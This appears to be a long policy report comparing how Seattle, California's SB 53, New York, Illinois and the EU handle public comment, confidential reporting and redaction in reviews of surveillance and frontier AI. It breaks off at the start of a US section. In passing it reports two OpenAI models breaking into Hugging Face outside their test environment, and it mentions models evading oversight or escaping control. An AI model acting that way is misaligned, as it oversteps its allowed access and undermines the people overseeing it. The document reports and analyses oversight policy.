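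Under the newer law, a city department that wants a surveillance technology must write a surveillance impact report and get the city council's approval. The Tenth Amendment Center (2017), an advocacy group that favored the law, explained that the department must first hold at least one community meeting, with an opportunity for public comment and written response. A volunteer advisory group, the Community Surveillance Working Group, writes its own assessment of the effects on privacy and civil liberties. The council can ignore the group's advice, and the law sets no standard that a technology must meet.

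The city began with technologies it already had. West Seattle Blog (2018) reported that the first comment period, in October 2018, covered draft reports on six of these 29 technologies. The city invited more than 60 community and civil liberties groups to take part and translated its summaries, according to a City of Seattle filing, but the pandemic delayed the work. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) says the city finished the original set, which it now counts as 28, in 2024.

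The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists 30 technologies, from license plate readers to the binoculars that utility staff use to read distant meters. The council approved all of them. This is only weak evidence that public comment makes no difference, because the city was already using most of the technologies and would have had to stop using any it rejected. The reports were also hard to read. In 2019 the trade publication Government Technology described finished reports of about 150 dense pages each.

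Some of the people who did read them felt ignored. Cynthia Spiess, a security researcher who had commented for years, told the South Seattle Emerald (*Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*, 2023) that the city's chief technology officer, in a letter to the council, had adopted none of the working group's recommendations. The officer reasoned that police policy or the impact reports already dealt with them. Spiess said only one council member questioned this response.

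### The cameras and the crime center

A better test came in 2024, when the city proposed three systems it did not yet have: police cameras on streets, microphones to locate gunshots, and software for a "real-time crime center" that would combine video and other data. The city took comments from February 5 to April 12 and published responses to some of them.

The working group found that the comments were "overwhelmingly negative," according to The Urbanist, a local news site. The group listed 12 major concerns, including privacy risks and a lack of clarity about how parts of the program would work. Most of its members did not support the cameras or the software as the city had described them.

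The mayor dropped the gunshot-detection microphones at the end of May. The city's register does not record whether the comments influenced that decision. The council approved the other two systems on October 8 despite objections from the working group and the city's Office for Civil Rights, The Urbanist reported.

The public may also have commented based on wrong information. Bick (2024) quotes an advocacy group's letter saying that a police captain promised on February 12 that officers would "absolutely not" actively monitor the camera feeds. On June 26, according to the letter, another police representative told the working group that officers would do so at least part of the time. The comment period had ended more than two months earlier. Seattle had no rule requiring a new comment period after such a change, or at least none that helped here.

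Vendors' trade secrets do not seem to have been the main problem in this dispute. Critics mostly wanted to know how the police would use the cameras, which the police could have told them without a waiver like the one AI Now proposed. A waiver might have helped critics learn about the software itself, since the working group was worried about features that recognize objects and clothing. The crime center now uses such a feature. Barnett's *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* describes a test in which the system found a pigeon when police searched for a person in gray trousers and a gray shirt.

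Young, Katell and Krafft, in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, took Seattle as their main case and found that city employees did not always recognize when a surveillance technology relied on an algorithm. If no one mentions the algorithm, the public is unlikely to comment on it. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) concluded more broadly that most US laws of this kind fail to manage automated systems such as facial recognition and predictive policing. Both findings support AI Now's decision to make the definition the first step.

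### Updates and the outside audit

Seattle's process is weaker once the council has approved a technology. A significant change in how a department uses it needs a new council vote, but the working group does not have to write a new assessment. The council had passed five such updates by September 2025. Two of them concerned the cameras and the crime center, which had been operating for only a few months.

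The Community Police Commission, a city oversight body, told the council that residents overwhelmingly opposed expanding the camera program. It warned of a growing risk that people outside the city government would misuse the footage, The Urbanist reported. On September 7, the police chief sent council members a memo about safeguards, and they approved the changes two days later.

In September 2024 the city also removed 16 of the original 28 technologies from its list, because it no longer used them or had decided that they did not meet its criteria. Its annual report on how surveillance affects different communities now covers only the remaining technologies. By contrast, AI Now wanted every system to go through regular renewal with new public comment.

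In March 2026 a new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused the expansion of the cameras and asked the Policing Project at New York University to audit the program. The auditors made 19 recommendations. They found that the police had no formal written policy on several important points, including how long to keep most footage. An official policy allowed the crime center to help with "serious and violent" crimes, but in practice the police included all kinds of misdemeanors. The vendor, Axon, had promised to leave new surveillance features switched off by default, but the promise was informal and could change at any time. The auditors also saw a risk that footage could reach federal agents. The Community Police Commission had given a similar warning a year earlier.

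A comment period ought to bring out details like these, but outsiders needed official cooperation and several months to establish them. The auditors' independence was open to question because the police chief sat on the Policing Project's advisory board until the city chose it for the audit, and Axon had paid for some of its earlier work. But the auditors published their criticisms, so readers could judge them. The audit somewhat supports AI Now's view that public comment works best alongside research access.

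Council members who voted for the cameras would say they heard the objections and disagreed. The Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified* (2026) says the crime center had helped solve at least 561 violent crime cases by the end of February. An elected council is entitled to decide that such benefits outweigh the commenters' fears. But the auditors thought the evidence for the benefits was thin. They noted that police statistics counted a case as "supported" if an analyst had done anything, such as checking a camera, whether or not it helped.

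### Which later proposals kept the comment stage

Proposals about government systems have been the most likely to keep public comment. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that an agency should need democratic approval before it adopts an algorithm. One model in the paper, for cities, is the surveillance law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to publish a report and discuss it at an open council meeting. Another is federal rulemaking, in which agencies must explain how the final rule responds to comments. Canada already requires algorithmic impact assessments within its government, although Selbst notes some doubt about how often departments complete them.

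No prominent proposal since 2018 for assessing private AI models appears to include a stage where anyone may comment on a draft and must get a reply. One reason may be that comment usually informs a decision by a public body. Seattle's council votes on each technology, and an agency under NEPA decides whether to approve a project. A private company generally decides for itself when to release a model. A law could still make the company publish a draft and answer its critics, as the developer of the Boston laboratory had to, but in Boston a state official then judged whether the answers were good enough. Without such an official, the company would judge objections to its own product.

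## California's frontier AI law and its rules on redaction

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires AI developers to publish documents about their most dangerous models and lets them redact parts of those documents. It does not require them to get an official's approval before releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill.

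SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. The law does not cover biased software of the kind that worried AI Now.

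### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and its handling of risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

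Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

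The transparency report is a bit like an impact statement, but the developer can publish it on the day of release, when criticism comes too late to affect the decision. It also need only contain summaries. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help with ten steps in making a pathogen, and the model succeeds at three. The developer might write that the model "gave limited help with some steps." This leaves out which steps, but nothing has been redacted, so the developer does not have to explain the omission. Summarizing therefore probably lets developers withhold more than the redaction rule does. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

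### What only the state sees

Developers send other information in confidence to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which normally deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must give OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries.

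Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is fairly narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it results in injury or death.

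The incident reports, internal-use assessments, and employобees' reports of dangers or violations are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption covers whole reports, so OES does not have to release the harmless parts, whereas a federal agency generally would have to under FOIA. The legislature reasoned that these reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

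Starting in January 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. The law requires no similar report on internal use. The public can therefore read a developer's method for assessing risks from internal use but not its findings. NIH, by contrast, summarized the findings it withheld from the Boston laboratory review.

### How the internal assessments became confidential

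An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions where necessary. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the most serious risks might emerge well before a model's release, and that publishing the assessments would help officials, experts and the public prepare for them.

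The committee relied partly on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts after his veto. The experts warned that capable systems might learn to evade the people and tools overseeing them, so oversight had to extend to what happens inside a company.

Legislators amended the bill on September 5. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), says they narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. The table compares the final law with the July bill, including the changes the committee had negotiated by then.

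| | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Summaries sent to OES in confidence |
| Framework | Describes practices "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Report at release | Results of assessments, and the reasons for releasing a risky model | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
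| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The redaction rule hardly changed. The July bill would have let a developer remove trade secrets and dangerous details from an internal assessment before publishing it. Legislators could have protected sensitive passages this way, but they chose to keep the whole assessment from the public. The September analysis still says that serious risks may emerge before release, but it no longer argues that the public should be able to prepare for them.

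### The argument over internal use

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected even to the confidential summaries. They told legislators that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from OES. The worry about theft is reasonable, because an office that holds risk summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target.

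The groups also said that the governor's experts had warned against this level of disclosure, but the passage they quoted doesn't really support them. It says that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, and that they need to be careful only with specific vulnerabilities, which they should first reveal to the people who can fix them. That seems closer to the July bill, with its published assessments and redactions, than to complete confidentiality.

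Developers also have a commercial reason to object. Competitors could learn from an assessment of internal use that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do. The Navy had a similar problem at West Loch. A company's plans usually become public when it launches the product, so a law could let it delay publishing the assessment until then. But people would then get no warning from the assessment while the company was still using the model privately.

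*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for more oversight of the models developers use internally. ARI says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capability levels inside a company before they are available to the public. It wants federal safety standards to cover models whether the developer sells them or only uses them itself. Developers would also file quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and report important changes within four business days.

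However, ARI would keep these filings confidential and give the public only a combined annual report. It would rely on government examiners to test models and inspect developers' safety practices. California has adopted the confidentiality but not the examiners. SB 53 requires OES to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review or verify the summaries about internal use.

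Publishing complete internal assessments would be hard to justify if some of them describe unfixed weaknesses. But the state could publish much more than it does now at little risk. In an annual report, it might disclose, for instance, that two of six developers had internal models that crossed the developers' own thresholds for dangerous hacking ability. This would show the public whether the problem was growing without identifying the companies or helping an attacker.

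### The redaction rule

When a developer publishes a framework or transparency report, it may make redactions that are necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its own cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

A developer may also redact material to comply with federal or state law. Whenever it redacts something, it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

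The public safety ground covers information hazards, so a developer can redact a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards without claiming it is a trade secret. A developer may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing. In July, the business groups asked unsuccessfully for a broader rule covering "other confidential or proprietary information."

The grounds for redaction are sensible, but the developer decides whether they apply, including what would endanger national security. Nobody has to approve its decision, and it does not have to send a regulator evidence to support it, whereas chemical companies must do so for most of their secrecy claims.

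The law does not specify how detailed an explanation for a redaction must be, or whether one explanation can cover several redactions. Suppose a developer's testers got a model to answer dangerous questions about pathogens, and the developer removes their method from its report. It could write, "We removed a method of bypassing the model's refusals because it still works." Readers would know that a safeguard had failed, and could ask when the developer would fix it. It could also write, "Removed for public safety," which tells readers almost nothing. A developer might claim that either explanation complies.

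One opponent of the July bill argued that even describing a redaction could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. That can happen, so the law lets the developer say less when explaining the redaction would itself cause harm. But this exception also helps a developer that simply prefers to be vague.

SB 53 sets no date for publishing redacted material. Developers must keep it for at least five years, after which they may delete it. The law has no equivalent to the chemical law's ten-year limit.

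The law also gives no agency an express right to see the full version. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let the state's attorney general request unredacted copies. The attorney general could presumably still obtain them in an investigation or lawsuit, and the duty to keep them makes most sense if someone might eventually ask for them. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Unlike someone who requests records under FOIA, a reader who suspects that a redaction is improper cannot ask a judge to review it.

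Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents are one possible check on redaction, because they can report violations of the law to the attorney general and the developer may not punish them for it. An employee who knows that a "public safety" redaction hides an embarrassing test result could use this protection. Outside testers might know just as much, but the September amendments removed the protection for contractors.

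### Who has to listen to outsiders

SB 53 gives nobody outside government a right to comment on a draft. Developers must include a way to contact them in their transparency reports, but they do not have to answer messages or respond to criticism of what they publish. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to OES. The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

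Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking into account input from academics, industry and others. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of influencing which models the law covers than of influencing whether a developer releases a particular one.

Critics can still publish their objections, and some could have legal consequences. A large developer must follow its own framework, so if a researcher shows that it skipped a test it had promised to run, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. An objection that the developer chose the wrong test does not expose it to a similar penalty.

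### The first year

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public tally of what developers have redacted under SB 53 or how they have justified it. The law doesn't require anyone to keep one, and the first OES report will cover incidents. This makes it hard to tell whether developers are using the rule honestly. Even a low number of redactions would be weak evidence of openness, because a developer can leave information out of a summary without marking the omission.

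In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome, including OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

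The idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law contains quite a lot about disclosure but very little about verification, especially since legislators dropped the audits.

Checking redactions would cost money because it would require additional staff with technical expertise. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly vote, estimated that OES might need low millions of dollars a year just to receive summaries, review incidents and write its reports. The cost of these checks would still be small for an industry whose large companies each earn more than $500 million a year.

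### What a redaction tells a reader

An outside check on redactions matters because a developer can hide bad findings among legitimate redactions. Suppose a developer has 100 findings about a model, 20 of which reveal a serious weakness, and it redacts all 20. It also redacts 20 of the 80 harmless findings for good reasons, such as protecting a trade secret. The published report then has 40 redactions, half of which hide serious weaknesses.

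A reader who knows these rates should therefore think that any redacted finding has a 50% chance of being bad:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.50

The reader would have put the chance at 20% before seeing which findings were missing. The 60 visible findings are all harmless, so someone who ignored the redactions would conclude that the model had no serious weaknesses.

The result depends heavily on how many harmless findings the developer redacts. If it redacted only 5% of them, there would be 24 redactions, and 83% would hide something bad. If it redacted 75%, there would be 80 redactions, and 25% would hide something bad. A developer with something to hide can therefore make each redaction look less suspicious by redacting more harmless findings.

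Now suppose an independent reviewer reads everything and restores any finding that the developer had no good reason to remove. If a quarter of the bad findings really are too sensitive to publish, the same share as for the harmless ones, the reviewer leaves five bad findings redacted and restores the other 15. Of the 25 redactions that remain, 20% hide something bad, the same share as among all the findings. A redaction therefore no longer gives the reader reason for suspicion, and most of the bad findings are public.

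Real reviewers would miss things, and in AI the bad findings may be more dangerous to publish than the harmless ones. The table shows how each would change the result.

| Outside check | Bad findings still redacted | Harmless findings still redacted | Chance that a redacted finding is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Reviewer restores two-thirds of the unjustified redactions | 10 | 20 | 33% |
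| Reviewer restores all of them | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Reviewer restores all of them, but 75% of bad findings are too dangerous to publish | 15 | 20 | 43% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for tests of misuse, because a method that defeats a model's safeguards both reveals a weakness in the model and helps attackers. Even an excellent reviewer could not make those redactions reassuring, but readers would know that each one had a good reason.

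An outside check would also help honest developers. Without one, readers cannot tell a company that redacts only what it must from one that hides its failures, so they have reason to distrust both. The numbers here are invented, and real readers would not know the rates. But EPA's reviews of chemical secrecy claims suggest that companies often claim more secrecy than they should when no one checks.

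The calculation also works only if readers can see where the redactions are. If the developer leaves the 20 bad findings out of a summary, readers will see no gaps to make them suspicious.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have since passed similar laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois followed on July 6 with a law that also takes effect in January 2027, though some duties start a year later.

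| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail," how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Grounds for redaction | The four listed above, or to comply with another law | Same | Same |
| Summaries about internal use | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
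| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The redaction rule in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to California's, including the duty to explain redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. An earlier version would have given the public a redacted safety plan and let the state's attorney general see the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As in California, legislators dropped the attorney general's access and a plan for independent audits.

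A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the state's law and can write rules. MultiState notes that the office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements." New York agencies normally have to take public comment on proposed rules and respond to it, so people could argue for stricter limits on redaction in general, but they could not demand an answer about a particular model.

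The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to providing the independent reviewer in the calculation. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the act's main section. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The main section includes the redaction rule, so an audit should in principle cover whether the redactions were necessary, though the act does not explicitly require the auditor to examine each one.

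The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the result. To prevent leaks, the developer can require the auditor to work on site, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes. These precautions answer much of the NRC's argument against a closed hearing at Diablo Canyon.

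The auditor cannot restore redacted material to the published documents. It writes a report describing any material violations, and the developer publishes that report within 30 days with "appropriate redactions." The developer may therefore be able to redact the auditor's criticism of its redactions. State officials also get the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the act still lets the developer withhold the same kinds of information.

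Illinois could fix much of this without revealing any secrets. It could require the auditor to report the number of redactions and how many were unnecessary, and forbid the developer to remove those numbers. In the example, readers would learn that 15 of the 40 redactions were unnecessary, though not what the 15 findings were, and the attorney general would know which company to investigate.

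## The European Union's confidential model reports and public summaries

Illinois lets a private auditor read what a developer has redacted, but it does not guarantee state officials the same access. In the European Union, officials get a full report on each of the most capable AI models, and the public gets a summary if the company has to publish one.

Both documents come from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can choose to sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm across a whole society. Companies must always assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks;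 and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The AI Act itself makes companies publish much less. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers must write technical documentation for officials and publish a summary of their training content. The summary might help an author find out whether a company trained its model on pirated books, but it is little use to someone worried about biological weapons. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the general approach as sending sensitive information in confidence to narrower audiences.

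### What goes in each document

The full document is called a Model Report. A company that has signed the Code must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The company does not need the office's approval before releasing the model.

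| Subject | What the full report must contain | What the public summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its general design, training, expected uses and standing instructions | Nothing specific |
| The decision to release it | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would fail | Nothing specific |
| Tests | All relevant results, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples from each | A high-level description of the results of the risk assessment |
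| Protections | All safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports, if available, or the reason there were none | Nothing specific |
| The next six months | How the company plans to develop the model further | Nothing specific |

A critic would probably most want to read the case for release, because it connects the test results to the decision to release the model. The company must also explain how it made that decision and whether anyone outside the company influenced it.

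The random samples let officials check how the company interpreted its own tests. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about pathogens, and the company's scoring software wrongly marks 10% of the answers as harmless. Five random answers would include at least one of these mistakes only 41% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

With 50 answers, the chance would be more than 99%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would need to in a case like this, but the public has no right to any samples.

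A company may redact the full report only if a national security law requires it to. If the US government classified test results for an American model, the company might have to withhold them from European officials too.

The company has much more freedom with the summary, which it must publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its safety or security measures, along with "sensitive commercial information", which is probably a broader category than the trade secrets that California lets developers redact. It does not have to mark or explain what it removes, and the Code sets no deadline for publishing the summary or releasing the rest.

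A company can also skip the summary if it considers the new model "similarly safe" to an older one. The new model must score no more than slightly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The older model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company has to justify the comparison to the AI Office but not to the public. Someone who finds no summary cannot tell whether the company is claiming this exemption, thinks publication is unnecessary, or is late.

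### Who can read the full report

Article 78 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces, requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the law to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information that companies give them, including source code. This duty does not apply where EU trade secret law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

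The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Panel members who need a company's documents must ask the office for help getting them, and the office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. According to the rules reproduced by Springlex (2025), the office must give the panel reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission can request the documents from the company and share them. Springlex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* shows that only the panel member handling the matter and named contributors may then read them, for a limited time.

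This is a form of restricted-access review, but the AI Office controls access. The panel has to ask the office for evidence even when it suspects the office has missed something. The duty to give reasons helps, as does a requirement that the office regularly report these requests and its decisions to a board of EU member states.

Companies must have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators get access to the model and relevant information about it, but the Code gives them no right to read the finished report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code also does not define what access is "appropriate".

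### Asking for the report

EU citizens and residents can request documents from EU institutions under a 2001 regulation, the EU's rough equivalent of FOIA. The regulation has exceptions for commercial interests and public security, so it protects hazardous findings more directly than FOIA does. Officials are normally supposed to examine each document and release any part that the exceptions do not cover. But for some kinds of files, the Commission presumes that everything is confidential and refuses requests without examining the documents.

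A dispute over the social media platform X suggests how the Commission might treat a request for a Model Report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks every year. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for the report on X's first assessment. The Commission refused, and later argued that it could presume the whole report was confidential. X eventually published a redacted version, but the journalist was not satisfied with the redactions.

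The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found in May that the refusal was maladministration. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions but cannot overrule them, wanted the Commission to read the report and explain why it could not release particular parts. The Commission replied that it could not possibly judge whether the report contained commercially sensitive information. The Ombudsman also rejected the Commission's argument that wanting to check whether a platform obeyed the law was a private interest.

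Someone asking for a Model Report would have a weaker case. The Ombudsman relied heavily on platforms' duty to publish their risk assessments, but neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a company to publish its full Model Report. In December 2024 the Commission also adopted a list of files it presumes are confidential, including those from proceedings under the Digital Services Act, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. Nobody seems to have tested whether a similar presumption covers Model Reports, but the Commission's internal guidance already applies presumptions to some kinds of file that no court has ruled on.

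### The first months of enforcement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

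An amending law postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products that the EU already regulates. The AI Office still got its powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. By November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

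It is much harder to find out how the public summaries are working. There seems to be no survey of which companies have published them or how much detail they contain. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI described in July how its safety work follows the Code, but a general description cannot replace a summary for each model.

The best available evidence concerns companies' frameworks for managing risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company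 that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies wrote these frameworks before the AI Office could fine anyone, so newer documents may be better. Still, the study gives little reason to expect detailed summaries from companies that can choose what to include.

### Relying on the regulator

The main advantage of this design is that someone outside the company reads the whole argument. An expert official can notice that a reassuring conclusion rests on a weak test, even if publishing the test would be dangerous. The company also has less reason to fill the full report with vague language, which was Selbst's main argument for confidential reporting. Officials can also start reviewing the report without first arguing with the company about every redaction.

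The AI Office could also compare the two versions and object if the summary is misleading. But the Code does not explicitly require this, and the X case is discouraging because the Commission had the full risk assessment and told the Ombudsman that it had not contested what X withheld from the public version.

The public must therefore trust the AI Office to check the company's work, and usually has no way to verify that it did so well. The Code does not require officials to publish their questions or say whether the answers satisfied them. People know roughly what the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November because a spokesperson described the questions. If the AI Office reads a report and raises no objection, outsiders cannot tell whether it found the case convincing or did not have time to examine it.

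The second possibility is realistic. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published before enforcement began, reported that some officials in the AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to respond to a major crisis. It also reported that talks with Anthropic had not given the office access to Mythos, a model that had caused alarm about cybersecurity. Anthropic had signed the Code, but a signatory does not owe a Model Report until it puts the model on the market. The Commission was still being criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

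Officials also depend on companies to report problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while operating outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies claim about matters such as test results and computing power used.

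Even a well-staffed office might struggle to compare reports. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still use their own criteria for many basic judgments, including what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would also help outsiders, because a company could probably reveal when it stops testing for cyberattack skills without revealing the attacks.

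### Commenting on the rules but not on a model

The EU was much more open when it was writing the Code. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part, according to Hill, and independent experts led the drafting. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, to ten in the final version. The drafters may have merged some of them, so the lower number does not necessarily mean weaker duties.

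Public comment on general rules mostly avoids the secrecy problem, because a draft rule contains no company's test results. A virologist could have argued during the Code's drafting that five samples per test were too few. Once a company releases a model, the virologist might suspect that the company has misread its results on pathogens, but the Code gives them no right to see those results or to get an answer.

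The Commission is taking a similar approach to another part of the AI Act, which will require some organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Anyone can comment on the draft template for these assessments until January 15, 2027. The organizations will send their results to a regulator, but the consultation covers only the template.

Any person or organization can now object to a particular model by reporting a suspected violation through an AI Office tool. Since the Code requires state-of-the-art tests, a researcher who shows that a company relied on an outdated one could have a serious complaint. But the researcher has to know which test the company used, and the summary may not reveal it. Companies' own channels can be narrower. OpenAI's form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, accepts requests for documentation and complaints about breaches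 of the Code's copyright chapter, but has no similar option for complaints about the safety chapter.

The EU could add a modest form of public comment without publishing the full reports. Companies usually have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office could invite comments on each published summary and ask the company to answer the important ones in its next update. The Code already requires companies to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks, so the office could start passing on outsiders' warnings now. The EU would probably have to change the Code to make companies reply in public.

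## The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models before release

In 2026 the US federal government began reviewing advanced AI models before release under a framework that only officials and selected companies have seen. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, has sued to get the text. In the EU, anyone can read the rules for model reports, although the reports themselves are confidential.

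### How a voluntary review began

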